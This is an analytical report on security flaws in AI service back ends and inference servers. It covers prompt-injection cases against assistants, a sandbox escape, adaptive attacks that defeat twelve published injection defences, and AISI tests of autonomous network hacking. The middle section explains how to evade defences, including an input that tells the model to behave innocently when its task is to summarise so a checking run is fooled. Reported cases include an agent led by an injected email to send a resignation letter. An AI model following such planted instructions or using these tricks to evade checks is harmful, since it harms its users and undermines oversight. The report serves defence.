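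A failed repair of LlamaIndex shows how hard it is to fix these flaws without blocking legitimate use. LlamaIndex ran database queries written by a model, and an attacker could use the ATTACH command to create files on the server. The AI repair tool blocked queries that contained dangerous words, so it also rejected harmless queries that had "attach" in a name. LlamaIndex's own developers had configured the database to block the action itself, which stopped the attack but still allowed ordinary reads.

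By contrast, between 27% and 44% of each AI tool's failed repairs kept the software working but left an attack open. In ChuanhuChatGPT, for instance, an AI repair cleaned the model's output on one route to the screen but missed another. The developers' patch cleaned it at the final step, which every message passes through.

### Do model-mediated flaws dominate?

The counts do not support the idea that most of the danger to these back ends comes through the model, even though half of the 41 flaws are critical and cases like EchoLeak attract a lot of attention. The 41 flaws are 1.4% of the 2,888 records and 35% of the 116 in LLM systems. In an earlier dataset that the LiLCVE study cites, an attack required a model in only 11 of 1,229 flaws, or 0.9%.

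Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, which examined 295 security advisories published on GitHub between January 2025 and January 2026. They found no new kind of programming error specific to language models. The most common errors were code injection, command injection and the unsafe loading of stored objects, as with pickle. They also classified a random sample of 100 advisories by hand, allowing more than one label for each, and linked 18 to prompt injection, 20 to giving a model too much freedom or permission, and 44 to the supply chain, meaning the models, data and software packages that a system depends on.

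The share of flaws that need a model thus ranges from under 1% to about a third, depending mostly on which flaws count as belonging to AI systems. All these studies also miss some relevant cases. LiLCVE covers only open-source projects, so it omits hosted assistants like Copilot, whose flaws often depend on the model. Its records end in 2025, before the Flowise flaws. LiLCVE also leaves unclear cases out of the 41, which makes an undercount more likely.

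Unclear cases are probably common, because advisories have no standard field for whether a model was involved. Shifat and colleagues also had to determine this by hand. Flowise is hard to classify because the same flaw is model-mediated for an outsider but conventional for someone with an account, who can supply the script without a model. In the ChatMate case, Microsoft's entry for the flaw in the host describes a container escape, so a researcher who read only that entry would not learn that the demonstrated attack began by manipulating a model through its input.

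The choice of projects may also affect the severity figures. When a platform pays for serious flaws, bug hunters have more reason to look for them, and minor flaws may go unreported. This would also affect conventional flaws in the same projects, so it casts more doubt on the 51.2% as a general figure than on the ranking of the two groups.

For an operator, the range of attack routes matters more than the small number of cases. Defending only against prompt injection would have left the vLLM video flaw and both of Hugging Face's loader flaws open, while keeping packages up to date would not, on its own, have protected against a newly discovered way to steer an assistant.

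### What a patch leaves unchanged

Most conventional flaws have a definite fix. Once a video decoder correctly checks that the data will fit in the buffer, the malicious file fails on every server that installs the new version, and neither resending it nor rewording the request gets past the check. The decoder may have other flaws, and developers can repeat an old mistake elsewhere, as they did with vLLM's address leak.

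A patch for a model-mediated flaw usually changes the software but not the model. vLLM's developers fully fixed one such flaw by removing `eval()` from the tool-call parser. A model could be persuaded as easily as before to write malicious code as a value, but the parser no longer ran it. The LiLCVE tests likewise check only the software, by giving it prewritten malicious output instead of calling a model. A patch passes only if the software handles that output safely.

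Such a repair is much harder when the product has to act on what the model writes. Flowise's April patch left the CSV Agent running the model's code, and a second patch had to follow. The April GitLab entry attributes the flaw to the lack of a proper sandbox for the script, while the August entry attributes it to insufficient cleaning of the data that goes into the prompt. A good sandbox limits the damage whatever the model writes. Cleaning a prompt means recognising a harmful request in ordinary language, which an attacker can reword endlessly. NVD's *CVE-2024-10950 Detail*, on a similar flaw in the tool gpt_academic, also identifies running generated code without a sandbox as the root cause.

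Copilot has the same difficulty with data. Microsoft repaired EchoLeak, but Copilot still had to read text from outsiders. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes more Copilot flaws, which Microsoft has also patched. These let an attacker get data out through a web page preview, or plant instructions in Copilot's memory that lasted beyond one conversation. Closing one route for stolen data does not stop the model from following other hidden instructions.

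ChatMate combined a manipulated model with a conventional software flaw. Microsoft's fixes closed the demonstrated sandbox escape but did not address the white-on-white text that had led Copilot to run the attacker's program. In *Phantom Keystrokes*, Fiehler (2026) plays down the specific bugs because they can be patched, and gives more weight to the number of assistants that can run code and read company data. This fairly describes the remaining risk but undervalues the patch, because an attacker who cannot escape the sandbox loses the live connection and has to find another flaw in the surrounding software to regain it.

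## Why vendor defences reduce the risk without ending it

Microsoft's repairs to Copilot closed particular routes for attackers but left the model able to follow instructions in a stranger's document. The NCSC and OpenAI both expect this weakness to last, and not only in Copilot. The argument for that view has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A language model reads its instructions and the material it is working on as a single stream of tokens.
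2. No known training method or filter reliably keeps the two apart.
3. Services give models useful authority, such as access to a user's email or the ability to call tools.
4. So some crafted inputs will get through and have real consequences.

The conclusion doesn't establish how often attacks succeed or how much harm they do, and vendors can do a lot to reduce both. It applies only to model-mediated flaws.

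### No equivalent of the prepared statement

Prepared statements reliably protect databases against SQL injection. David C, a technical director at the NCSC, warns in a December 2025 post on its website, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, that many security professionals misunderstand prompt injection because they assume it resembles SQL injection. He thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have a comparable fix.

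The post gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a sentence in a CV that tells the model to approve it for interview. A database processes a query and a customer's name differently, but a model processes the scoring instructions and the CV in the same way, using all the text so far to predict the next token. Developers can mark the CV as data, train the model to give instructions in such text less weight, or check the CV for suspicious instructions first. David C sees these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. These measures can still make an attack harder, but lists of forbidden phrases are a poor choice for the same reason that Flowise's list of forbidden code failed.

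This explains why nobody can offer a guarantee, but training may still make a model follow the distinction almost every time. A developer who uses prepared statements knows that no input will become a command, while one who trains a model can only try many inputs and see whether any of them works. The strength of the argument therefore depends largely on the results of such tests.

OpenAI takes much the same position on its own products. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), it writes that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. The admission carries some weight because a company that sells such agents has good commercial reasons to say the opposite.

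To find weaknesses before outsiders do, OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent. The attacking model drafts a malicious instruction, a simulator shows how the agent would respond, including its private reasoning, and the attacking model can revise the draft several times before finalising it. In one test, the attacking model planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI then trained the agent against the new attacks and strengthened the software around it. OpenAI has an advantage because outsiders can't see the agent's reasoning, but they need to find only one attack that OpenAI has missed.

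The Decoder, a technology news site, objects that the comparison with scams shifts responsibility onto users. Users can learn to recognise a scam, but only OpenAI can repair its model. This is a fair complaint about responsibility, but the forecast may still be right.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence with a fixed list of known attack prompts, or with a general-purpose attack program that is not adapted to the defence and has little computing power. A defence can do well on such a test by learning to recognise the examples. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) put 12 published defences through harder tests. Several of the researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which sell models that need such defences.

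Their attacks were adaptive, meaning the attacker changed them in response to the defence. In the automated versions, a program proposed inputs, tried them on the defended model, scored the results and used the scores to produce better inputs. Some versions used a language model to write variations on the most successful inputs, while others also trained the attacking model on its results. The researchers also held an online contest with more than 500 human participants.

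The table shows how often the automated attacks succeeded. The attacker had first searched for a good input, so the percentages are a poor guide to the chance that a single attempt would work.

| How the defence works | Defences tested | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adds wording to the prompt that marks trusted text, repeats the user's request or discourages harmful answers | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
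| Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% for MetaSecAlign, 100% for the others |
| Uses a separate filter to detect attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% for PIGuard, above 90% for the others |
| Runs a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task for Data Sentinel, up to 95% for MELON |

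The reported attack success rates for most of these defences were near zero in their original tests. MetaSecAlign, for instance, let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks.

The MELON defence is easier to defeat when the attacker knows how it works. It runs the task a second time, with the model told only to summarise the material. If the model makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from an instruction in the material and not from the user. The automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without information about this method. With that information, it soon produced instructions that told the model to behave innocently if its task was to summarise, and its success rate rose to 95%.

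Filters had a different weakness, because many successful inputs looked like ordinary office notes, as EchoLeak's email did when it passed Microsoft's classifier. A stricter filter would catch more of them but also block more genuine messages. People were even better than the search program at finding such inputs. On a selection of cases that both attempted, the program succeeded in 69% and the human contestants together succeeded in all of them.

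Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers generous conditions because they wanted to find out whether anyone could break the defences, not how much effort it would take. They put no tight limit on computing power, and the program attacking the filters could see each filter's confidence score, which a commercial service could keep secret. Two of the 12 defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are also meant to stop jailbreaks, which matter less for the back end. The results refute the claim that these defences are robust. But a defence that forces an attacker to run a long search still keeps out casual attackers, and the researchers consider filters useful for that.

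The paper also gives some reason for optimism. Training image recognition models on a fixed set of attacks failed, but training them on new attacks that a program generated throughout the process made them meaningfully robust, at least to the kinds of attack it used. OpenAI's automated attacker applies a similar idea to language models.

### Better scores in 2026

Newer models resist prompt injection much better than older ones. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the model withstood 99.79% of attack queries in the company's own test of indirect injection, up from 96.23%. For direct injection, the figure was 99.99%. OpenAI had dropped two older tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them. But the company trains its models against an automated attacker and tests them with the same family of attacks, so these scores may not hold against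 attackers who use a different approach.

The security firm Gray Swan provided a more independent test, with 1,810 attacks on agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer. OpenAI estimates an 8.5% chance that at least one of up to 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed against GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but the attacks came from contests held by April, and nobody had rewritten them to defeat GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's models have also improved on Gray Swan's tests. In June, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 had the best result yet on one of the firm's prompt injection benchmarks.

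A vendor's best score doesn't apply to all of its models. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol failed 2.87% of the time on what appears to be OpenAI's own test. That is nearly 14 times the failure rate of GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model.

The risk also depends on the model's task, and in tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, restricting the task reduced it far more than adding safeguards did. VentureBeat reports that an attack failed in all 200 attempts when the model was writing code in a restricted environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded without additional safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

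A product can also have weaknesses that a test of its model misses. The ReLeak attacks on Copilot, for example, also needed a way to get the data out, and a customer could not have told from the model's resistance score whether one existed.

### What a thousand attempts can do

A success rate of one in a thousand sounds low. But if each attempt has a probability p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

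1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attacker can send 1,000 emails for almost nothing. If each email has an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Independence is a strong assumption, though, because it requires that one failed attempt gives no information about whether the next will fail. Published results don't fit that assumption well. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, Gray Swan's strongest attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time at the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. The table compares these results, and those for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer without safeguards, with what independence would predict.

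| Model | Success at first attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |

The likely reason is that some situations are much harder to attack than others. Attacks on the easy ones succeed early, and further attempts on the hard ones mostly fail. The simple formula therefore overestimates what an attacker can achieve by repeatedly attacking the same target.

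Applying the average success rate to every attempt may not exaggerate the danger from an attacker who will accept any victim. Suppose one company in a thousand has an assistant that always falls for a certain email, and the others never do. The average success rate is 0.1%. If the attacker picks one company at random and sends it the email 1,000 times, the chance of success is still 0.1%. If the attacker sends the email once to each of 1,000 companies picked at random, the chance of reaching at least one vulnerable company is about 63%.

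The formula also leaves out what attackers learn from their failures. An input that works once is likely to work again on other customers of the same service. Attackers can often practise on an account of their own instead of the victim's, much as Lahav rented a copy of Copilot's sandbox to study it.

Defenders can learn from failed attempts too. David C recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack and the failed calls may reveal it early. If a provider suspends an account after 20 suspicious attempts, the figure for 200 attempts becomes much less relevant, at least until the attacker opens more accounts. The victim's own logs are less useful if the attacker practised elsewhere and sends only the finished email.

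### A fooled model in a safe system

Fooling a model doesn't have to lead to a break-in. A bank limits what a cashier can pay out in case a fraudster deceives one. Similarly, a service can be safe even if its model sometimes follows the wrong instructions, provided the software around the model prevents harmful actions. This is the best reply to the persistence argument because it holds even if models continue to be fooled.

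The NCSC's advice rests on the same idea. In security, a "confused deputy" is a program that can be tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. Developers can repair an ordinary program with this flaw, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to plan for that. He suggests they ask what would happen if an attacker had direct access to every tool the model can use, and then limit those tools with ordinary software. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be the wrong choice.

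#### CaMeL's separate plan

David C points to a 2025 design by researchers at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich as one of the first major publications on this approach. The design, called CaMeL, keeps decisions about what to do away from text that an outsider may have written. Suppose an office manager asks an assistant to find the total on a caterer's latest invoice and email it to the accounts department:

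1. A planning model sees only the manager's request. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the total and sends it to accounts.
2. A reading model extracts the total from the invoice. It cannot use any tools.
3. An ordinary program called an interpreter carries out the plan and labels each piece of data with its source.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against the operator's rules. One rule might allow emails only to addresses that came from the manager or the company's directory.

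If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to send the company's bank details to a stranger, the reading model may try to follow it. But the model can only return text in place of the total, so it can't add a step to the plan or choose a new recipient.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a later paper on using CaMeL in companies, compares the design with a sandbox. If a sandbox allows outgoing email, a fooled model can send confidential data in a believable message. CaMeL can block that message because it checks where the data came from as well as whether the program may send email.

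The protection therefore differs in kind from a 99.79% test score, because rewording the attack doesn't help as long as the interpreter works and the rules are right. But the caterer could still make the reading model return a false total, which would go to the accounts department as planned. The rules would permit this because the recipient is correct.

CaMeL also makes an assistant less flexible. The planning model has to write its program before the invoice is read, so it can't do much with a request like "deal with whatever the caterer wants". Someone has to write rules for each tool, and rules that are too strict will block legitimate work. Using separate models to plan and to read also takes more computation.

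The plan's programming language is another weak point. CaMeL uses a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that some of the features it keeps make it difficult to give strong guarantees about the flow of data. For example, an error can make a Python program jump to a different step, so an attacker who can cause an error might influence what the program does next, even though no labelled data has gone anywhere it shouldn't. The paper proposes a simpler language designed for security, with limited loops and explicit conditions. This would be easier to check but would allow fewer kinds of plan.

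#### Less access while reading strangers' text

Least privilege, the practice of giving each component only the access it needs, is simpler to add to an existing service. David C reports a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. Under this rule, Copilot would have lost access to the company's files as soon as it read EchoLeak's email. If the software also removed anything it had already retrieved, the prompt would have contained nothing confidential to steal, though the email could still have distorted the answer.

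People often want an assistant to combine outside and inside information, which makes it harder to protect. An employee answering a customer's complaint needs both the complaint and the customer's order history. The service could let the model read only that customer's orders, but this is less convenient to build than giving it access to everything the employee can see. For Atlas, OpenAI suggests that users keep the agent logged out of websites unless the task requires an account, and give it specific tasks instead of asking it to do whatever their email requires.

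Isolation is no substitute for these limits, because model-written code needs the user's data inside the sandbox with it.

#### Asking the user first

A service can also ask the user to approve actions with serious consequences, such as sending an email or buying something. The user in OpenAI's resignation test would presumably have refused to send that letter. But a changed digit in a long account number would be much easier to miss, and people who must approve dozens of harmless actions may stop reading the requests.

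It matters whether the model or other software decides when to ask for the user's approval. OpenAI gives its agents a written policy on when to ask. In simulated office tasks with confusing instructions and permissions, the policy cut the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra. It did not reduce GPT-6 Astra's rate of data leaks, which went from 4.3% to 4.5%. These tests mainly measured agents' mistakes, so they don't show how well the policy works against an attacker. A model that has accepted an attacker's instructions might also ignore the policy, since both are text in its prompt.

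A check outside the model avoids that problem. Blockchain News describes one called Safe Url, which OpenAI uses when ChatGPT is about to send data from a conversation to another party. It either shows the user the data and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. This can work even after an attacker has manipulated the model. But it can stop only the transfers it detects, and EchoLeak got past a comparable barrier by sending data through an approved Microsoft service.

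These measures greatly weaken the persistence argument for services with a narrow purpose. TicketOracle's assistant needs to look up concerts and has no reason to contact an administrative service. The argument is stronger for a general assistant such as Copilot, whose vendor can reduce the harm but probably can't eliminate it without removing features that customers pay for.

### Why ordinary flaws persist even though patches work

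Conventional flaws persist for other reasons. Operators install patches late, and developers keep adding code, which can introduce new flaws. In principle, developers could remove every such flaw from a program that never changed.

A security flaw can remain common for years even when a reliable fix exists, as SQL injection did. David C recounts that researchers first described the attack in the 1990s, but it peaked around 2010. By then, many websites depended on SQL databases, and few had dealt with the risk. Better defaults and methods made the flaw rare after a decade of breaches. David C fears that prompt injection will cause a similar wave of breaches if companies build generative AI into most of their applications before designing for this risk.

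Even a fairly careful operator can spend much of the year exposed. Suppose the developers of an inference server announce and fix four serious flaws a year, and the operator takes 30 days to install each patch. If these periods don't overlap, attackers will have about 120 days a year, or a third of the time, to exploit a flaw that already has a patch. Installing each patch in three days would reduce this to 12 days. How much the delay matters depends on how soon attackers start to use a newly published flaw.

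Operators have reasons to delay an update, which might change a model's answers, break a customer's application or require restarting expensive machines that are busy with requests. They may also not know that they need it, as when the FFmpeg flaw turned out to affect vLLM. A company running a product built on vLLM must also wait for that product's supplier.

Hosted services avoid this delay, though their vendors can be slow too. AI tools may help developers write patches sooner, although they repaired only about a quarter of the model-mediated flaws in the LiLCVE tests. These tools won't shorten the wait when a patch is ready but the operator hasn't installed it.

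New features work against this progress because they can add flaws. vLLM's address leak, for example, returned when the software added support for another request format. The total number of flaws in a server can therefore stay the same or rise even as those in the old code are fixed. Operators can limit this by turning off features they don't use, but they have to keep the ones their customers want.

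## How the risk may grow or shrink

In 2023 the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* forecast how generative AI would affect safety and security over roughly the next 18 months, a period that has now ended. It covers risks from fraud to terrorism, and two of its judgements concern the systems behind AI services. It predicted that building generative AI into important systems would give attackers new targets, and it listed prompt injection and attacks on computing power. It also rated generative AI as "unlikely" to fully automate computer hacking by 2025, which on its printed scale means a probability of 25% to 35%.

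The table compares these judgements with later events. AISI is the AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests advanced models.

| Forecast | By the end of 2025 | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection gives attackers new targets | Researchers had made Copilot leak data by sending an email | Researchers had held a live conversation with a victim's Copilot |
| Attackers target computing power | Researchers had stalled their own server with five requests a minute | Researchers had found more such attacks, again on their own servers |
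| AI is unlikely to automate hacking fully | No model had completed AISI's simulated attack on a weakly defended network | AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, and two models had taken over a hardened test network |

The forecast was right about new targets, but that was a fairly safe prediction. Stumpp had already used prompt injection to get MathGPT's key, and researchers had been designing inputs that waste computing power since at least 2020.

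The judgement about hacking was harder to make, and it held for the period it covered. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the simulated attack in April 2026. One outcome can't show whether 25% to 35% was the right probability, but the assumption that automated hacking would still be unlikely in 2026 proved wrong within months.

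The analysts also expected AI to amplify existing risks more than create new ones. Three years later, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, similarly blamed the growing danger on old weaknesses that attackers can now find and exploit on a far larger scale, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The NCSC also expects that the UK will likely face AI attacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, according to AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026). On the 2023 scale, "likely" would mean a 55% to 75% chance, though the word may have a looser meaning in the news report.

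### More servers, more authority, more formats

Consistently measured, multi-year counts of exposed inference servers are hard to find. The growth of AI services is an imperfect guide to exposure, because a new Copilot subscriber joins a back end that Microsoft already maintains, while a company that installs vLLM adds another server that needs regular patching. Sysdig, a cloud security company, warns in *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) that organisations often install such servers outside their normal security reviews.

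The number of vulnerable servers can rise even as operators secure a larger share of them. If 1,000 servers are open to the internet and 10% have a known flaw, an attacker can break into 100. If the total then grows to 4,000 while the vulnerable share falls to 5%, the attacker can break into 200.

The risk can grow faster than the number of tools a model has. If any tool's output can influence how the model uses any other, five tools create 20 routes from one tool to another, and ten create 90. Most will be harmless, but developers have to check them. ChatMate, for example, combined Copilot's new code sandbox with Copilot's existing access to the victim's mail and files.

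Better models offset some of this risk. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate in OpenAI's test of indirect prompt injection was about one-eighteenth of the previous figure. If that improvement carried over to real use, an assistant that read 18 times as many malicious documents would be fooled about as often as before. Each successful attack would do more harm if the assistant had gained access to more systems.

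New input formats also add risk, as the vLLM video flaw showed. A text-only server would have avoided both that flaw and one in LMDeploy that somebody tried to exploit within hours.

### LMDeploy: 13 hours from advisory to attack

LMDeploy, an inference server developed by Shanghai AI Laboratory, fetches images for the model from links that clients send. Before version 0.12.3, it did not check whether a link led to an internal address, so a stranger could use it to reach the cloud metadata service or other private systems. This server-side request forgery flaw is CVE-2026-33626.

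NIST's *CVE-2026-33626 Detail* classifies the flaw as server-side request forgery, as do Sysdig's researchers, who observed the attack. CipherWatch's *LMDeploy RCE Vulnerability CVE-2026-33626 Weaponised in the Wild 13 Hours After Disclosure* mistakenly describes a different and more severe flaw, in which the server loads a malicious stored object and runs the attacker's commands. It also dates the disclosure to 24 April 2026, two days after Sysdig had published its account. CipherWatch's advice to install version 0.8.4 could have done real harm, because operators who followed it would still have been running vulnerable software.

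Sysdig had set up a honeypot, a decoy server that attracts attackers so researchers can watch them. The first attack on it consisted of ten requests over eight minutes. The attacker tried to reach the metadata service and databases on the server's own machine, checked whether the server could contact the outside world, and tried an administrative command. They also switched between two models, perhaps expecting one to refuse. A refusal would not have prevented the forgery, since the server fetches the link before the model receives an image.

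How quickly the attack came depends on which announcement starts the clock.

| Announcement | Published (UTC) | Time until the first observed attack |
|---|---|---|
| LMDeploy project's own advisory | 18 April, 15:09 | 84 hours 26 minutes |
| Entry in the US vulnerability database | 20 April, 21:16 | 30 hours 19 minutes |
| GitHub's main advisory page | 21 April, 15:04 | 12 hours 31 minutes |

Sysdig counts from the last of these because people can't easily search the advisories of individual projects. That fairly measures how long an ordinary operator had to react. But the attacker may have been following the project directly, and would then have had three and a half days to prepare.

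The attack came after about 13 hours. An operator who relies on GitHub's main page and patches after seven days, or 168 hours, therefore leaves the server vulnerable for another 155 hours after attackers are known to be active. An operator who patches within 12 hours avoids that first attack with about half an hour to spare. Because the attack came so quickly, an operator who takes 30 days is exposed for almost the whole delay, 707 of 720 hours.

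These hours measure the opportunity for an attack, but attackers might never target a particular server. Sysdig saw only attacks on its own decoys, so someone may have attacked a real server earlier. Sysdig also sells tools for detecting such attacks, which gives it a reason to publicise fast ones. One fast case can't show how quickly attackers exploit a typical flaw.

LMDeploy was attacked even though it is relatively obscure. It has fewer than 8,000 GitHub stars, a rough sign of popularity, while vLLM has about ten times as many. Sysdig found no published attack code at the time, but the advisory named the affected file and explained the missing check. Sysdig argues that an AI model can turn such a description into a working attack. This is plausible, but the company does not show that this attacker used AI.

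Fast patching also had to continue after April. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63764* (2026), published on 21 July, records another server-side request forgery flaw in LMDeploy. The server now checked the original link but not where a redirect led.

### What AISI's test shows about AI attackers

On 1 December 2026, AISI published the results of testing three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, the simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The models had to take administrative control of the company's research systems without human help. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, Zero Energy had no weakness planted for models to find. The NCSC had helped review its design.

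GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra might still fail some runs, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

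The conditions matter as much as the scores. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, stresses that the team had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the public versions. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists other limits:

- No person or AI system was responding to the attack, although automated protection was running on the machines.
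- AISI had turned off some Windows protections because they didn't work well in the simulation.
- The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small and had no cloud systems or real users.
- A configuration error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

Other conditions made the test harder. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the models had no internet access, and the configuration error gave them no login credentials. AISI regards the results as a minimum, because a larger budget or a human guide might improve them.

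The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Comparing that with the five months AISI spent building the network, as some press coverage did, is not very informative because building a network and breaking into one are different tasks.

The Zero Energy test is mainly evidence about what an attacker could do after a crafted input succeeds. It did not measure how well a model could craft a malicious video or dataset, because Zero Energy was an ordinary company network. Because of the configuration error, the models started much like an intruder who already controls a machine inside the network, which is roughly where the crafted datasets left the agents at Hugging Face. If an AI attacker can get from there to administrator rights for a few hundred dollars, a flaw in a single file reader becomes more dangerous, even though the flaw itself has not changed. AISI plans to test the two starting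 points separately in the next version.

Tests on real software are more relevant to the search for new flaws in inference servers. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results from challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This improvement came in about two months. Neither model solved any challenges in the "Elite" category. Both did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to difficulty.

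#### How long restrictions can hold

OpenAI limits who can use these abilities. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company introduced stricter isolation and monitoring for GPT-6 Astra. Approved security professionals can apply for a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer requests, while the public version has tighter safeguards. This keeps the strongest form of the model away from most attackers, as long as the safeguards work and nobody steals the model or an approved user's account.

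OpenAI can't restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In 2025, AISI found that the best of these were six to ten months behind the leading models on cyber tasks. The gap had narrowed by early 2026. If the gap were six to ten months, open models comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra would appear between about May and September 2027. AISI warns that its earlier measurements do not predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps, so these dates are only a rough guide to how long operators have to prepare.

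### AI-assisted attacks on real organisations

The evidence from real attacks changed during the autumn of 2026. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, officials still saw no rise in exploitation to match the number of flaws vendors were finding. Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

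These statements are compatible because they measure different things. When attackers start using AI for work they used to do by hand, the number of AI-assisted attacks rises even if the total number of attacks stays the same. Investigators may also take weeks to work out how an attack happened. A marked rise in AI-assisted attacks is a reason for concern, but it doesn't show how much the total has grown or how many of the attacks were on AI services.

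The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses in these attacks were new and that the AI agents' tools gave attackers no new capability. The changes were in speed, scale, persistence and cost. Attackers were combining publicly available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The models that reached outside systems during companies' own security tests that summer also mostly used basic methods, such as using exposed credentials.

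This is partly encouraging, since existing protections still work against familiar weaknesses. But an attacker working by hand might give up on a small company's inference server after an hour, while an agent can keep trying at very little cost. Operators who relied on being too minor to attract attention are now much less protected.

### Finding and repairing flaws first

AI helps defenders with the same work. Horne said it was enabling people to find and fix flaws faster than ever. Large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most AI servers use, had patched more than a thousand in a month.

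Developers have some advantages over attackers in the search for flaws. They can examine code before releasing it, and one correct fix removes a flaw for everyone who installs it. An attacker who later finds the same flaw can use it only against people who haven't updated.

David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, nevertheless expects AI to help attackers more, because defenders can't yet use it as freely. An attacker whose automated attempt fails usually just tries again, but an operator who lets an AI agent install patches and change settings on a production server without supervision may interrupt the service for every customer. Publishing a repair can also show attackers where to look, as with LMDeploy. AI-assisted repair therefore helps operators who install updates quickly, but it can temporarily increase the danger for those who don't.

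After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told organisations to make fewer systems reachable from the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Having fewer reachable systems also protects operators who can't patch that quickly.

#### Proofs that a flaw is absent

Formal verification could reduce the need for urgent patches. A formal proof shows that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers, while a test checks only the inputs someone tried. Another program checks each step of the proof. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written such proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs it had found.

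Such proofs used to take a great deal of work. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. The comparison slightly favors the new project, because the seL4 proof establishes that the kernel does what its specification requires, while some of the new proofs cover much less. One of Anthropic's examples shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error, as long as the input stays below a set size and the program does only one thing at a time.

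Even a limited proof like this would be valuable for the software that reads uploads. The vLLM video attack depended on writing past the end of a buffer, and a decoder proven never to do this would have stopped it. The same proof wouldn't have stopped LMDeploy's image loader from fetching an internal address, because the loader made no memory error. Somebody would have needed to state the rule about internal addresses before Claude could prove that the program obeyed it. GRIEF's findings would be even harder to rule out by proof, because they involved many requests overlapping in time. And a proof about the software can't show that a model will ignore instructions hidden in an email.

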